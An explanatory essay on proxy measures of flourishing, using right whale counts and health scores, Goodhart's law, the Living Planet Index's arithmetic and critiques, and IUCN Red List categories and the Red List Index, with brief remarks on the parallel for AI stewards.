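# Population counts and survival metrics as proxies for the flourishing of those in a steward's care

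## Stewards, wards and proxy measures

A proxy measure is a quantity that people track because the thing they care about is harder to measure. Anyone responsible for the well-being of others ends up relying on such measures. Wildlife agencies count animals, estimate how likely a species is to survive and measure its remaining genetic variety. A government, a hospital or an AI system with people in its care faces much the same problem, because nobody can directly measure how well a life is going. Conservation scientists have used proxies for decades, including headline figures such as the Living Planet Index, and they know many of the ways these can mislead. Hardly anyone has published work applying that experience to AI, so most of the comparison between the two fields is inference.

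Researchers have measured both the number of North Atlantic right whales and their condition. They can recognise individuals in photographs by their callosities, patches of rough skin on the head that form a different pattern on each whale. *State–space mark–recapture estimates reveal a recent decline in abundance* (Pace, Corkeron and Kraus, 2017) describes the result as a near-complete census, which is very rare for a free-ranging whale. *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024* (Linden, 2025) uses the same photographic records to estimate that the population grew from 289 in 1990 to 430 in 2008, an increase of almost half.

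The whales' condition, by contrast, worsened. Rolland, Schick and colleagues (2016), in *Health of North Atlantic right whales Eubalaena glacialis over three decades*, scored photographs of 622 whales for body condition, skin condition, whale lice around the blowholes and marks on the skin in front of the blowholes. They then used a statistical model to turn the scores into a monthly health estimate for each whale, from 0 to 100. The average for adult males and older juveniles, the group they used to represent the population, fell from 79.8 in the 1980s to 75.2 in the 1990s and 72.5 in 2000–2008. These averages were still within the 70–90 range typical of healthy whales, but health declined in every age and sex group over the three decades.

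The two measures sometimes agreed. Between 1998 and 2000, health dropped sharply, births nearly stopped and the count fell slightly. A few years later, the measures moved in opposite directions. Linden's estimate rose from 365 in 2003 to 401 in 2006, while mean health fell from 73.2 in 2001–2003 to 71.4 in 2004–2006.

The count peaked at 483 in 2011, fell to 359 by 2020 and recovered to 384 by 2024. The newest estimate, which CBS News reported in *Right whale population drops, reversing recent trend and alarming scientists* in November 2026, is 382. The evidence only partly supports the claim that health scores predicted the crash, though Rolland and colleagues did suggest that health may give warning before births and deaths do. Pirotta, Tyack and colleagues (2024), in *Decreasing body size is associated with reduced calving probability*, estimated that full-grown length has shrunk by about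 4.4 centimetres with each successive birth year since 1977, though they had few measurements of the oldest whales. In a year when she could breed, an 11-metre female had at most a 14 percent chance of calving, against 56 percent for a 14-metre one. Poor growth in individuals therefore eventually lowers the population by reducing births. Linden's model also shows survival dropping after 2010, but Pirotta and colleagues found no support for an effect of length on survival, and ships and fishing gear kill whales of any size.

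### Some definitions

A steward is an agent with power over others and a duty to look after them, such as a fisheries agency, a park warden, a parent, or possibly an AI system. A ward is an individual or population in the steward's care. Flourishing is how well the ward's life goes in all respects that matter, of which staying alive is only one.

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures to judge how the wards are doing. It is a proxy when it stands in for a goal that is harder to measure, and a target when someone earns a reward for raising it. The same number can be all three. Linden's estimate is an indicator of abundance, the number of individuals in a population. A newspaper reader who takes it as a sign that the whales are well is using it as a proxy. It would become a target if a legislature tied the fisheries agency's budget to it.

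Neth's philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes three ways a proxy, such as test scores for education or step counts for health, can relate to its goal. It may cover only some of the things that make up the goal. It may cover all of them but combine them too crudely, for instance by giving equal weight to unequally important things. Or it may be correlated with the goal without being part of it. Which of these describes a whale count depends on what the steward cares about. The count covers part of the goal if the steward wants whales both to exist and to be healthy, but it is at best a correlate if the steward cares only about their health.

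Neth calls it proxy failure when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. Typically, the proxy keeps rising while the goal it stands for falls.

### Who the ward is, and what the steward wants for it

"How are the whales doing?" is ambiguous. The ward could be each whale or the population, and the steward could want the ward to exist, to be healthy or to have a good life. People often shift between these meanings. For a population, existing means not going extinct, but for an individual it means not dying, and every whale eventually dies however well the population is managed. Health also means different things for the two. Rolland and colleagues point out that biologists have often assessed population health from growth, reproduction and mortality, whereas their own scores describe the bodies of individual whales. It is not obvious that a population can have a good life, except as shorthand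 for its members having good lives.

The average health of individual whales can rise because sick whales have died. In the whale data, no animal whose health score fell below 32.5 remained alive, and each such death removes a very low score from the average. A steward whose wards are individual whales should not count such a rise as an improvement.

Conservationists built most of their indicators for populations. Pace and colleagues call a decline in abundance an accepted indicator of concern for threatened species, and the right whale count served that purpose by detecting the downturn after 2010. Such an indicator fails if it misleads a steward about the steward's actual ward and goal, not merely because it ignores whether individual whales are hungry or in pain. In practice, populations and individual animals often need the same things. Michael Moore, a whale trauma specialist whose team's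 work Duke University publicised, argued that fewer injuries and better health would improve individual whales' welfare and could also reverse the population's decline.

A herd and the individual animals in it sometimes need different things, so what counts as good management depends on which of them is the ward. The Oostvaardersplassen is a Dutch nature reserve on reclaimed land, where managers introduced cattle, horses and red deer from 1983 onwards to keep the grass short for geese. After a hard winter, the Dutch government appointed an international commission, ICMO2. Its report, *Natural processes, animal welfare, moral aspects and management of the Oostvaardersplassen* (2010), describes how managers intervened as little as possible while both the herds and the number of animals that died in late winter grew quickly. Television viewers saw starving animals, and the German broadcaster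 DW found local people smuggling in hay at the risk of a fine.

Someone whose ward is the ecosystem can see winter deaths as part of how a natural population works, but the people with the hay saw each horse as a ward. The commission placed the animals "in between" wild and domesticated, and concluded that managers owed care to individual animals as well as to their environment. It judged the herbivores' welfare broadly similar to that in comparable ecosystems, but held that managers must keep unnecessary suffering to a minimum. It recommended more shelter, no artificial feeding, and shooting animals in poor condition earlier in the winter. Earlier shooting would lower the winter survival rate, or at best leave it unchanged, even though it was meant to spare doomed animals weeks of starvation.

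### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people gain by raising a number, which nobody in the examples so far has done. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law is closely related and holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

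These sayings do not explain why the collapse happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their paper is not about wildlife, but an invented example of a game warden illustrates the mechanisms well. Suppose a ministry wants thriving deer but cannot easily tell whether deer are thriving, so it judges the warden of each reserve by the number of deer in it.

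The regressional mechanism comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. Whoever picks the highest scores picks cases in which the goal is high, but also cases in which a large error happened to raise the score. Suppose the ministry gives its annual prize to the warden with the most deer. The winner has a decent reserve, but his count was also raised by a mild winter and a herd that wandered in from next door. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise both follow bell curves of equal width, a reserve that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points better than the average reserve. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, but it is fairly benign on its own, because in this model the prizewinner is still probably better than most, though not by as much as his score suggests.

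Extremal failure occurs when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which its link to the goal was observed. Beyond that range the link may change, either because the original rule was a simplification or because other factors begin to dominate. In a sparsely stocked reserve, a rising deer count usually means that the deer are eating well and breeding. If the warden keeps adding deer until they strip the pasture, further increases leave the herd hungrier. Something similar happened at the Oostvaardersplassen, although nobody was rewarded for increasing the herds. After 2000, as the herds approached the limit of what the land could support, annual mortality rose and became more erratic.

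In causal failure, the steward's intervention breaks the connection that made the measure informative. This can happen even when the steward measures accurately, understands the original relationship and acts in good faith. The ministry could once judge the deer's health by their number because good pasture made them both numerous and healthy. Now the ministry tells the warden to raise the count, and he shoots the wolves. There are more deer but the pasture is no better, so a high count is no longer evidence that they are well fed.

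The adversarial mechanism requires another party with its own aims, who knows which measure the steward relies on and exploits it. That party can do this through any of the other mechanisms. Here the warden wants a promotion and doesn't much care about deer, so he drives the neighbouring herd across the boundary the week before the census, or counts the same animals twice. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the cobra effect, named after a story they call "supposed", in which the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

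Several of these mechanisms often operate together. Manheim and Garrabrant also argue that the damage depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they single out AI. A more capable optimizer would have more ideas for raising a deer count than a warden does, and more time to try them.

### Three kinds of fault

An indicator may be inaccurate, it may accurately measure the wrong thing, or it may be sound until someone attaches a reward to it. Only the last is a case of Goodhart's law. It matters which problem an indicator has, because a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

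Tiger counts are clear examples of bad measurement. For about thirty years Indian officials estimated tiger numbers by tracking pugmarks, or paw prints, a method that Down To Earth's *Imaginary tigers* dismissed as inadequate. Later surveys also had problems. The University of Oxford's *Flawed method puts tiger rise in doubt, study calls for new approach* (2015) reported that researchers had found inherent flaws in index calibration, in which surveyors relate an easily recorded sign of tigers to careful counts at a few sites and then extrapolate. The flaws cast doubt on a reported 30 percent rise in India's tigers over four years. Tiger numbers may well have risen, but the survey was weak evidence of it. A better counting method would fix this problem.

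A more precise count would not help a steward learn whether right whales were healthy. Linden's 95 percent interval for 2008 runs from 428 to 432 whales, which is about as precise as wildlife counts get. The count was a very good measure of abundance but hardly measured health at all, so a narrower interval would only have increased misplaced confidence in it. It was a poor proxy for health even though nobody had manipulated it. Whether this is a fault depends on the steward's goal, and one who wanted only to prevent extinction could find much less wrong with the same series.

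The third fault is the hardest to foresee because the indicator has a good record. Neth describes a university department that starts to maximize its publication count. At first its research improves, but then its members stop caring whether a paper is original or significant and flood the journals with variations on the same one. Someone who checked beforehand might have found that departments that published more did better research, and this would have been true of departments that were not yet rewarded for each paper.

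In 2005 the Indian government set up a task force after tigers vanished from Sariska, a protected reserve in Rajasthan. According to the Tiger Task Force's *Joining the Dots* (2005), managers believed until 2004 that they had more than 20 tigers, then lowered their estimate to 16–18 that year. There may have been only six to ten left, and poachers killed those. Funding would have been a misleading indicator too, since Sariska received more than twice as much per square kilometre as the average tiger reserve.

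The Task Force found that the census at Sariska was negligent and that officials misreported the numbers, so the measurement was bad and probably also corrupted. Its account does not establish how much of the error was deliberate. Staff had also stopped properly keeping the daily log of animal sightings, which could have shown that the census was wrong. The Task Force proposed a new counting method, which addresses the bad measurement, and independent audits that could build or ruin the reputations of state leaders. The audits would make the tiger count more of a target by giving those leaders more reason to want a flattering number. Whether the audits help depends almost entirely on how independent the auditors are.

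## Counting animals: the Living Planet Index

The Living Planet Index combines records from thousands of species, whereas whale and tiger counts each follow only one. It produces a single number for the world's vertebrates (mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians). The conservation organisation WWF started it in the late 1990s and now produces it with the Zoological Society of London (ZSL), which does the calculations. Governments have used it since the mid-2000s to judge progress towards international biodiversity targets. It is an indicator of abundance, though many people read it as a proxy for the state of nature.

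The latest edition, WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026), gives an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022. According to ZSL's *Living Planet Index* page, the figure covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species, and the decline was 95 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean and 80 percent in Africa. Wang (2026), reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *报告：全球野生动物种群规模52年间锐减73%*, lists declines of 85 percent in fresh water, 69 percent on land and 59 percent at sea.

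### How the calculation works

The Living Planet Index is calculated from a large collection of population time series. A population here means animals of one species monitored in one place, by one method, in at least two different years. The records can be head counts, densities, or stand-ins such as nests and breeding pairs, according to *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, ZSL's guide to its method (Deinet, Marconi et al., 2024). The index can combine these units because it uses only the ratio between one year's value and the next. Before calculating the index, ZSL removes series that overlap with others, species living outside their native range, and any population that would noticeably shift the result on its own.

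The method relies on ratios and logarithms, which don't work when a population falls to zero. If a series contains a zero, the team adds 1 percent of the average of the non-zero values to every value in the series. A population recorded as 100, 100 and 0 becomes 101, 101 and 1.

The team then smooths the series and fills in missing years. If there are six or more records, it fits a flexible curve, called a generalised additive model, to them. If there are fewer, or the curve fits badly, it assumes a constant percentage change between one record and the next. For example, a population of 100 in 1980 and 50 in 1990, with no records in between, would be treated as falling by 6.7 percent a year.

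Every population now has a value for every year between its first and last record. The team takes the logarithm of each year's growth:

λ = log₁₀(population this year ÷ population last year)

No change gives a λ of 0, a doubling gives +0.301 and a halving gives −0.301. ZSL caps λ at +1 and −1, which limits the yearly change used in the index to a tenfold rise or fall.

The team averages λ in stages, first across all the populations of a species in a region, then across all the species in a group, such as birds or mammals. Reptiles and amphibians form one group, called herptiles. The regions are biogeographic realms, large areas with their own characteristic wildlife, such as the Palearctic (Europe, North Africa and northern Asia). The team then averages the groups into realms and the realms into three systems (land, fresh water and sea), giving more weight to groups and realms with more known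 species. The three systems count equally in the global figure.

Averaging logarithms is the same as taking a geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. Suppose a species has two populations, and one falls from 100 to 80 while the other rises from 50 to 55. Their λ values are −0.097 and +0.041, which average −0.028. Converting back gives 10^−0.028, or 0.94, so the species has declined by 6 percent.

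The last step chains the years together, starting from a value of 1 in 1970:

index this year = index last year × 10^λ

If the global average λ were −0.028 in the first year and −0.010 in the second, the index would fall from 1 to 0.94 and then to 0.92. The 2022 value is 0.27, an average fall of about 2.5 percent a year.

### What a 73 percent decline means

The 73 percent figure is the average decline across the populations in the index, not the share of the world's wild animals that have disappeared or the share of species in decline. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that 50 percent of the populations in the index were declining, 43 percent were increasing and 7 percent were stable. The average is steeply negative because the declines tend to be larger than the increases, and because many of the worst declines are in groups that the index weights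 heavily.

Readers also cannot follow the trend by comparing editions. Ritchie points out that the whole line, including its early years, has moved as ZSL has added populations and changed which ones it includes. The reported declines of 69 percent in 2022 and 73 percent in both 2024 and 2026 therefore do not by themselves show a sudden loss followed by a pause.

Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022), an explainer last updated in October 2026, shows how much the index can differ from a count of animals. Between 1980 and 2017, the number of black rhinos fell from 3,795 to 160 in Tanzania and rose from 30 to 50 in Botswana. Together the two countries lost 95 percent of their rhinos. Averaging the two countries' changes gives a decline of 15 percent with the arithmetic mean and 74 percent with the geometric mean. None of these three percentages shows that one population was collapsing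 while the other was recovering.

Suppose one population falls from 10,000 to 5,000 while another rises from 10 to 20. Their λ values, −0.301 and +0.301, cancel, so the index does not change, even though the total number of animals has fallen by about half, from 10,010 to 5,020. The index would also stay the same if the large population doubled and the small one halved, although the total would roughly double.

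This happens because each population counts once, whatever its size. One animal in the population of 10 affects the index as much as 1,000 animals in the population of 10,000. In the terms used earlier, the ward is the population, so a steward who cares about each animal needs a different measure.

### The case for a geometric mean

A geometric mean can miss the loss of half the animals, but an arithmetic mean is worse. In the invented case, the two populations changed by factors of 0.5 and 2, which have an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so an arithmetic index would have risen by 25 percent. If both populations returned to their original sizes the following year, the index would rise by another 25 percent and end 56 percent above its starting value of 1. A geometric index would correctly end at 1.

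Adding up all the animals would avoid this problem, but the total would mostly reflect a few very abundant species, and the rhinos could die out without visibly changing it. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* (McRae, Cornford and colleagues, 2025) defends relative abundance as an early warning, since populations shrink before species go extinct. That is a good reason to care about proportional losses in small populations.

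The ecologists Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch are among the index's sharpest critics, but in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (2024) they also defend the geometric mean. They argue that populations grow and shrink by multiplication, so it makes sense for a doubling to offset a halving.

Toszogyova and colleagues also reject an earlier criticism of the index. In 2021, Buschke and colleagues simulated populations that were equally likely to gain or lose the same number of animals, and found that the index fell even though the average population size held steady. Toszogyova and colleagues reply that such populations are not really stable. Their sizes diverge, many become rare, and any that reach zero stay there, so eventually all of them would die out. The index should therefore fall. In Toszogyova and colleagues' own simulations of populations that fluctuated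 around a fixed level, the index stayed flat.

Buschke's group also argued that the smoothing curve can misjudge the first and last values of a series that fluctuates a lot, which this reply does not address. *Accounting for random population fluctuations in the Living Planet Index*, a summary of the 2021 study, says that random fluctuations had exaggerated the decline by 9.6 percent, but that the study confirmed substantial declines since 1970 and did not invalidate the index.

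A drawback of the geometric mean is that it reacts strongly to very large falls. Our World in Data gives the example of ten populations, nine stable and one that falls by 99 percent. The arithmetic mean shows a decline of about 10 percent, and the geometric mean a decline of 37 percent. Toszogyova and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Leung and colleagues in which removing the populations with the steepest declines, fewer than 3 percent of the total, turned the overall trend from a fall into a rise.

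Removing only the worst cases will improve any average, so ZSL tests the index by removing the extremes at both ends. In the 2026 edition, according to Our World in Data, removing the most extreme 5 percent changed the result by only a few points, and removing the most extreme 10 percent reduced the decline from 73 to 64 percent. A small number of collapsing populations therefore affects the result considerably, but they do not account for all of the decline.

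### Sparse records

Many of the series have very little data, and some contain just two records. Toszogyova and colleagues illustrate the danger with a stable population of three animals. One survey records 3 and then 5, and another records 3 and then 1, so one second count is two too high and the other is two too low. But the first error multiplies the recorded population by 1.67, while the second divides it by 3. The geometric mean of the two changes is about 0.75, so the index falls by a quarter although the population has not changed.

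The index falls in this example only because the first count is right both times. If equally many other surveys had started with the wrong count and ended with the right one, going from 5 to 3 and from 1 to 3, the errors would have cancelled out and the index would have ended at 1. Counting errors lower the index only if early and late records differ systematically. That could easily happen if, for example, biologists tend to start monitoring a population when it is unusually large. *Widespread declines of formerly common species reshape local assemblages over time*, a study of trends at 4,748 sites, corrects for a related effect, in which species with extreme first counts can show trends that are only random fluctuation.

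Whatever the cause, sparse series pull the index down. Toszogyova and colleagues found that excluding series with only two records made the decline 14.3 percentage points smaller, and requiring at least ten made it 26.4 points smaller. ZSL's own tests also show that sparse data affects the result. Our World in Data reports that the 2026 decline shrinks from 73 to 40 percent without populations that have less than ten years of data. Deinet and colleagues found in 2024 that the number of records made much more difference than the number of years between the first and the last.

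In the most striking case, a single declining population of vipers supplied all four records of reptiles and amphibians in the data for the Palearctic land realm from 1974 to 1977. Because each year's index is a multiple of the previous year's, this early decline lowered the index in every later year. Toszogyova and colleagues calculated that the Palearctic index, which ended at 0.826 (a fall of 17 percent), would have ended at 1.721 (a rise of 72 percent) without those four records.

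ZSL has excluded this population from the index since 2020, according to *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, a reply by McRae, Marconi and colleagues first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. They say they also routinely recalculate the index without individual populations to find others like it. To test whether sparse data from the 1970s explained the global result, they started the index in 1980, 1990 or 2000 and found average declines of between 2.5 and 2.8 percent a year, much the same as when starting in 1970. This is good evidence that a few early records do not explain the global decline, but it is less informative about regional indices, where a handful of populations can still represent a whole group.

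### Weights

Scientists have monitored birds and mammals in Europe and North America far more closely than tropical frogs, so a simple average would mostly describe wealthy, temperate countries. ZSL therefore weighted each group and realm by its number of known species. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, calculated a global decline of 58 percent between 1970 and 2012 with the new weights, against 20 percent without them. On land, the weights changed a 15 percent rise into a 38 percent fall.

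The reasoning is sound if the monitored species are typical of their group, but some groups have very few monitored species. In the 2017 data, 18 species represented the 2,480 known reptile and amphibian species in the realm covering sub-Saharan Africa, where reptiles and amphibians make up 41 percent of the weight for land animals. Weighting corrects for the shortage of tropical records by relying more heavily on the few that exist, so any error in them has a larger effect on the index.

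### Zeros

A zero in a series may mean that a population has died out, that the animals have moved, or that the surveyors missed them. Adding 1 percent of the average treats all three cases as a roughly hundredfold fall, which the cap limits to tenfold in any one year. The 1 percent is arbitrary, and changing it would change the calculated decline.

People seldom start monitoring a place where there are no animals, and Toszogyova and colleagues confirmed that more series end in zeros than begin with them. As a result, the false falls outweigh the false rises. When the researchers removed all the zeros, the global decline shrank from 67 to 48 percent. On land it shrank from 63 to 29 percent, while at sea it barely changed.

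McRae and colleagues object in their reply that this discards real extinctions, which are the very thing a conservation indicator should detect. They add that Toszogyova and colleagues had switched off the tenfold cap and had split each series that had a zero in the middle, which left more short series to throw away. They recalculated the index up to 2016 under different choices:

| Treatment of the data | Index in 2016 (1970 = 1) | Decline |
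|---|---|---|
| ZSL's published method | 0.38 | 62% |
| Zeros treated as missing | 0.62 | 38% |
| Zeros removed and series split | 0.64 | 36% |
| The same, without series of fewer than five records | 0.84 | 16% |
| The same, with the tenfold cap restored | 0.73 | 27% |
| Zeros treated as missing, no splitting, no series of fewer than five records, cap on, overlapping series removed | 0.71 | 29% |

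The objections are fair, but the headline figure still depends on zeros and sparse series. Even in the last row, which undoes the steps that McRae and colleagues criticise most, the decline is less than half the published one.

Their better argument is that some of the apparent improvement may come from discarding data from places where wildlife really is doing badly. The critics' full set of filters removes 79 percent of the land populations in the Neotropics (Central and South America), which carry the most weight of any land realm, but only 18 percent of those in the Palearctic. The filters would also remove records of 42 African bird species, whose collapse researchers have documented over 20 to 40 years, because each series has only two data points.

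To separate the effect of zeros from that of missing data, Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues simulated stable populations in *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, a 2026 preprint whose authors include members of the ZSL team. The index stayed flat when they deleted values wherever the real database has gaps, but inserting zeros wherever the real database has them was enough to make it decline. Most of the decline came after 1980, as zeros became more common in the records.

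This shows that zeros alone can produce a downward trend in the index. It doesn't show that the real trend is false, because a zero in the real database may be a local extinction, while the zeros added to stable simulated populations were all errors. Cruz-Rodríguez and colleagues recommend working out which zeros are errors and which are local extinctions. In Canada, where researchers could inspect every series closely, they judged that the zeros were probably missed observations and treated them as missing data. McRae and colleagues report that this made a negligible difference to the Canadian index, so the Canadian result doesn't settle how to treat zeros in the global index.

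### What remains in dispute

Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova, in *Reply to* McRae and colleagues, accept that each of ZSL's choices has some justification, but object that including sparse series, weighting by species richness and counting zeros as steep falls all push the index downwards. They would rather examine the spread of trends across individual populations and study extinctions separately. Studies that take a similar approach have found increases and decreases to be surprisingly well balanced.

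Both sides accept that nobody knows the true average decline. The available records could overstate it, since ecologists often study species that are already in trouble, or understate it, since protected areas are overrepresented. McRae and colleagues found in 2017 that 63 percent of the land sites in the database were in protected areas, against the 13 percent expected if sites were spread evenly. Many populations that vanished when people cleared their habitat for farming were never counted, and correcting the arithmetic would not supply the missing data.

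The index is good evidence that many vertebrate populations have shrunk badly, but weak evidence for any particular percentage, because the measurements and the choice of what to average both add uncertainty. These faults can all arise without anyone gaining by changing the number.

### If someone were paid to raise it

Rewarding stewards for raising the index would add a further problem. Doubling a population of 10 raises the index exactly as much as doubling a population of 10,000, but takes 10 extra animals instead of 10,000. Stewards would therefore do best by finding tiny populations and doubling them. This is an inference from the formula, and no conservation agency is known to have done it.

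In an index of 100 equally weighted species, each with one monitored population, doubling 14 of the populations would raise the index by 10 percent even if the other 86 did not change. If those 14 populations had 10 animals each, the steward would need to add only 140 animals. Doubling a fifteenth would offset the halving of a population of any size, even one of a million. With ZSL's weights, the steward could raise the index even more by choosing a poorly monitored group in a species-rich realm, where one population affects the index a great deal, as the vipers did.

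McRae, Cornford and colleagues note that England is legally committed to increasing species abundance by 10 percent in the long term, and that it will measure progress with an index similar to the Living Planet Index. They warn that the country could reach the target through large recoveries in a few species or small recoveries in many, and that policymakers need to know which has happened.

At first the incentive might do some good, because very small populations are often in the most danger. But the index rises by the same amount whether the steward restores a wetland until its ten birds become twenty or releases ten captive-bred birds just before the survey. If the released birds starve over the winter, the index will fall the following year unless the steward releases ten more.

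## Extinction-risk categories and measures of recovery

A steward who mainly wants to keep species from dying out can try to estimate the risk of extinction directly. Here the steward's ward is the species as a whole. The best-known indicator of this kind is the Red List, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a network of governments and conservation organisations, began compiling in the 1960s.

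In order of increasing risk, the categories are Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. A species counts as threatened if it is Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. Species that scientists know too little about go into a separate category, Data Deficient. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 assessors had evaluated 172,620 species and found 48,646 of them threatened.

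### How a species gets its category

Assessors compare each species with five criteria, lettered A to E. The thresholds below come from IUCN's *Summary of the five criteria (A-E)*.

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Population decline over 10 years or 3 generations, whichever is longer | at least 30% | at least 50% | at least 80% |
| A. The same, if the causes are reversible, understood and over | at least 50% | at least 70% | at least 90% |
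| B. Small range: extent of occurrence | under 20,000 km² | under 5,000 km² | under 100 km² |
| B. Small range: area of occupancy | under 2,000 km² | under 500 km² | under 10 km² |
| C. Small and declining population: mature individuals | under 10,000 | under 2,500 | under 250 |
| C. Rate of decline, over the longer period | 10% in 10 years or 3 generations | 20% in 5 years or 2 generations | 25% in 3 years or 1 generation |
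| D. Very small population: mature individuals | under 1,000 | under 250 | under 50 |
| E. Calculated probability of extinction | at least 10% in 100 years | at least 20% in 20 years or 5 generations | at least 50% in 10 years or 3 generations |

Mature individuals are those able to breed. The extent of occurrence is the area of the smallest convex shape that encloses everywhere the species lives. The area of occupancy is the part of that area the species occupies, which assessors measure in squares two kilometres across.

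To qualify under B, a species with a small range must also meet at least two of three conditions: it is severely fragmented or lives in very few locations, it is still declining, and its range or numbers fluctuate extremely. A species can qualify under C with a slower decline than the table gives if its population is split into small groups, concentrated in one group or fluctuating extremely. A species can also qualify as Vulnerable under D if it lives in a tiny area where a single plausible threat could quickly wipe it out.

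A species needs to meet only one criterion to be listed as threatened, and it is placed in the highest category for which it qualifies. For example, a hypothetical lizard has a wide range and a generation length of two years. The spread of farms has reduced its population by 40 percent in ten years, to 2,000 mature individuals. It qualifies as Vulnerable under criterion A. However, it is listed as Endangered because it qualifies for that category under criterion C, with fewer than 2,500 mature individuals and a steady decline equivalent to about 23 percent in five years.

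The IUCN Red List places a species in the highest threat category it meets under any one criterion. Akçakaya and colleagues compare this to the way an emergency doctor treats a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging them all. The rule also helps when data are missing, since assessors can use whichever criteria they have information for. They most often use criterion B, which is based on geographic range and doesn't require a population count.

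The categories are difficult to test by waiting to see which species die out, because a Critically Endangered species often attracts help. If it survives, the assessors may have been wrong or the help may have worked. Researchers have therefore tested the criteria on past cases. In one test that Akçakaya and colleagues describe, assessors looked at pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, using only data from before the extinction. They placed the extinct species in high-risk categories and the survivors in low-risk ones. In simulations, the criteria also identified doomed species long before they disappeared. These results are good evidence that the categories measure extinction risk, but in the test on pairs of species, different assessors interpreted the same evidence very differently.

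### From categories to an index

The Red List Index combines the categories into one number for a group of species. Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, give the formula:

Red List Index = 1 − (sum of all species' weights) ÷ (weight for Extinct × number of species)

The Red List Index gives each species a weight of 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered or 5 for Extinct. It excludes Data Deficient species. The index is 1 if every species is Least Concern and 0 if every species is extinct. *Improvements to the Red List Index* explains that an earlier formula gave results that depended partly on how often assessors repeated their assessments.

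Here is the calculation for ten invented species:

| Category | Weight | Number of species | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least Concern | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Near Threatened | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Endangered | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Critically Endangered | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All | | 10 | 13 |

The index is 1 − 13/(5 × 10), or 0.74.

Suppose that over the next ten years the two Vulnerable species each fall from 9,000 mature individuals to 5,000, the Endangered species falls from 2,400 to 600, and the Critically Endangered species falls from 45 to 9. The four Least Concern species each lose 15 percent of their numbers. If all of them have wide ranges and short generations, none moves into a higher-risk category, so the index stays at 0.74.

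The two Vulnerable species lost 8,000 animals without changing this index. But a stable species that slips from 1,010 mature individuals to 990 can move from Near Threatened to Vulnerable, which would lower the index by 0.02.

Butchart and colleagues acknowledge that the broad categories make the index fairly insensitive, but they point out that even a rough population estimate will usually put a species in the right category. The index can therefore include almost every species in a group. The Living Planet Index would register the declines in the example, but it needs repeated counts, which exist for far fewer species.

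The equal steps between weights are another simplification. Butchart and colleagues also describe weights that reflect the actual differences in risk: 0.0005 for Near Threatened, 0.005 for Vulnerable, 0.05 for Endangered, 0.5 for Critically Endangered and 1 for Extinct. With these weights, moving a species from Critically Endangered to Endangered counts 900 times as much as moving one from Near Threatened to Least Concern, whereas with equal steps the two improvements count the same. Most published versions use equal steps because the risk-based weights produce an index that responds to little except species entering or leaving the Critically Endangered category.

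Chance can also lower the index, because the thresholds are closer together for small populations than for large ones. A small population that shrinks is therefore more likely to cross a threshold than a large population that grows by the same amount, according to *Neutral theory reveals the challenge of bending the curve*. Such a fall can still be accurate, since a species that has become rare by chance is at greater risk, but it should not all be blamed on people.

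### Separating recoveries from discoveries

Most species that change category do so because scientists have learned more about them or revised their classification. *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN* (Lin, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) found that about 1 percent of assessed species changed category each year between 2007 and 2024. Depending on the year, only 5 to 33 percent of those changes reflected a real change in the species' status, so an index that included every change would mostly track the progress of research.

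IUCN asks assessors to say whether each change in a species' category is genuine, and only genuine changes affect the trend in the Red List Index. Suppose assessors listed a frog as Endangered in 2004, but a survey in 2014 finds dozens of previously unknown colonies, which qualify it as Least Concern. If nothing suggests that the frog has spread, the assessors also change its 2004 category to Least Concern, which is called back-casting. This raises the index for both years, so the discovery doesn't look like a recovery.

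Back-casting means that a government can't improve its trend just by sending out more surveyors. But assessors still have to judge whether the frog spread or was there all along, and they may have little evidence. They also assume that today's category has always applied unless they have evidence that it hasn't, so an unrecorded decline will look like stability.

Downlisting means moving a species to a lower-risk category. IUCN also requires that the species has not met the criteria for the higher category for at least five years. This makes downlisting less likely after a brief improvement, such as a release of captive-bred animals that soon die.

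### Newton's argument

Newton (2011) argued in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* that making the Red List Index a policy target would change how conservationists behave and how they assess species. A rising index would then be weaker evidence that species in general had become safer.

The index now has the kind of role that concerned him. In 2022 governments adopted the Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which commits them to reducing extinction rates and risks tenfold by 2050. Butchart and colleagues report that the index is a headline indicator for that goal. Each country's national report will come with the index value already filled in, but governments may substitute their own indicator, which could let them choose the more flattering number.

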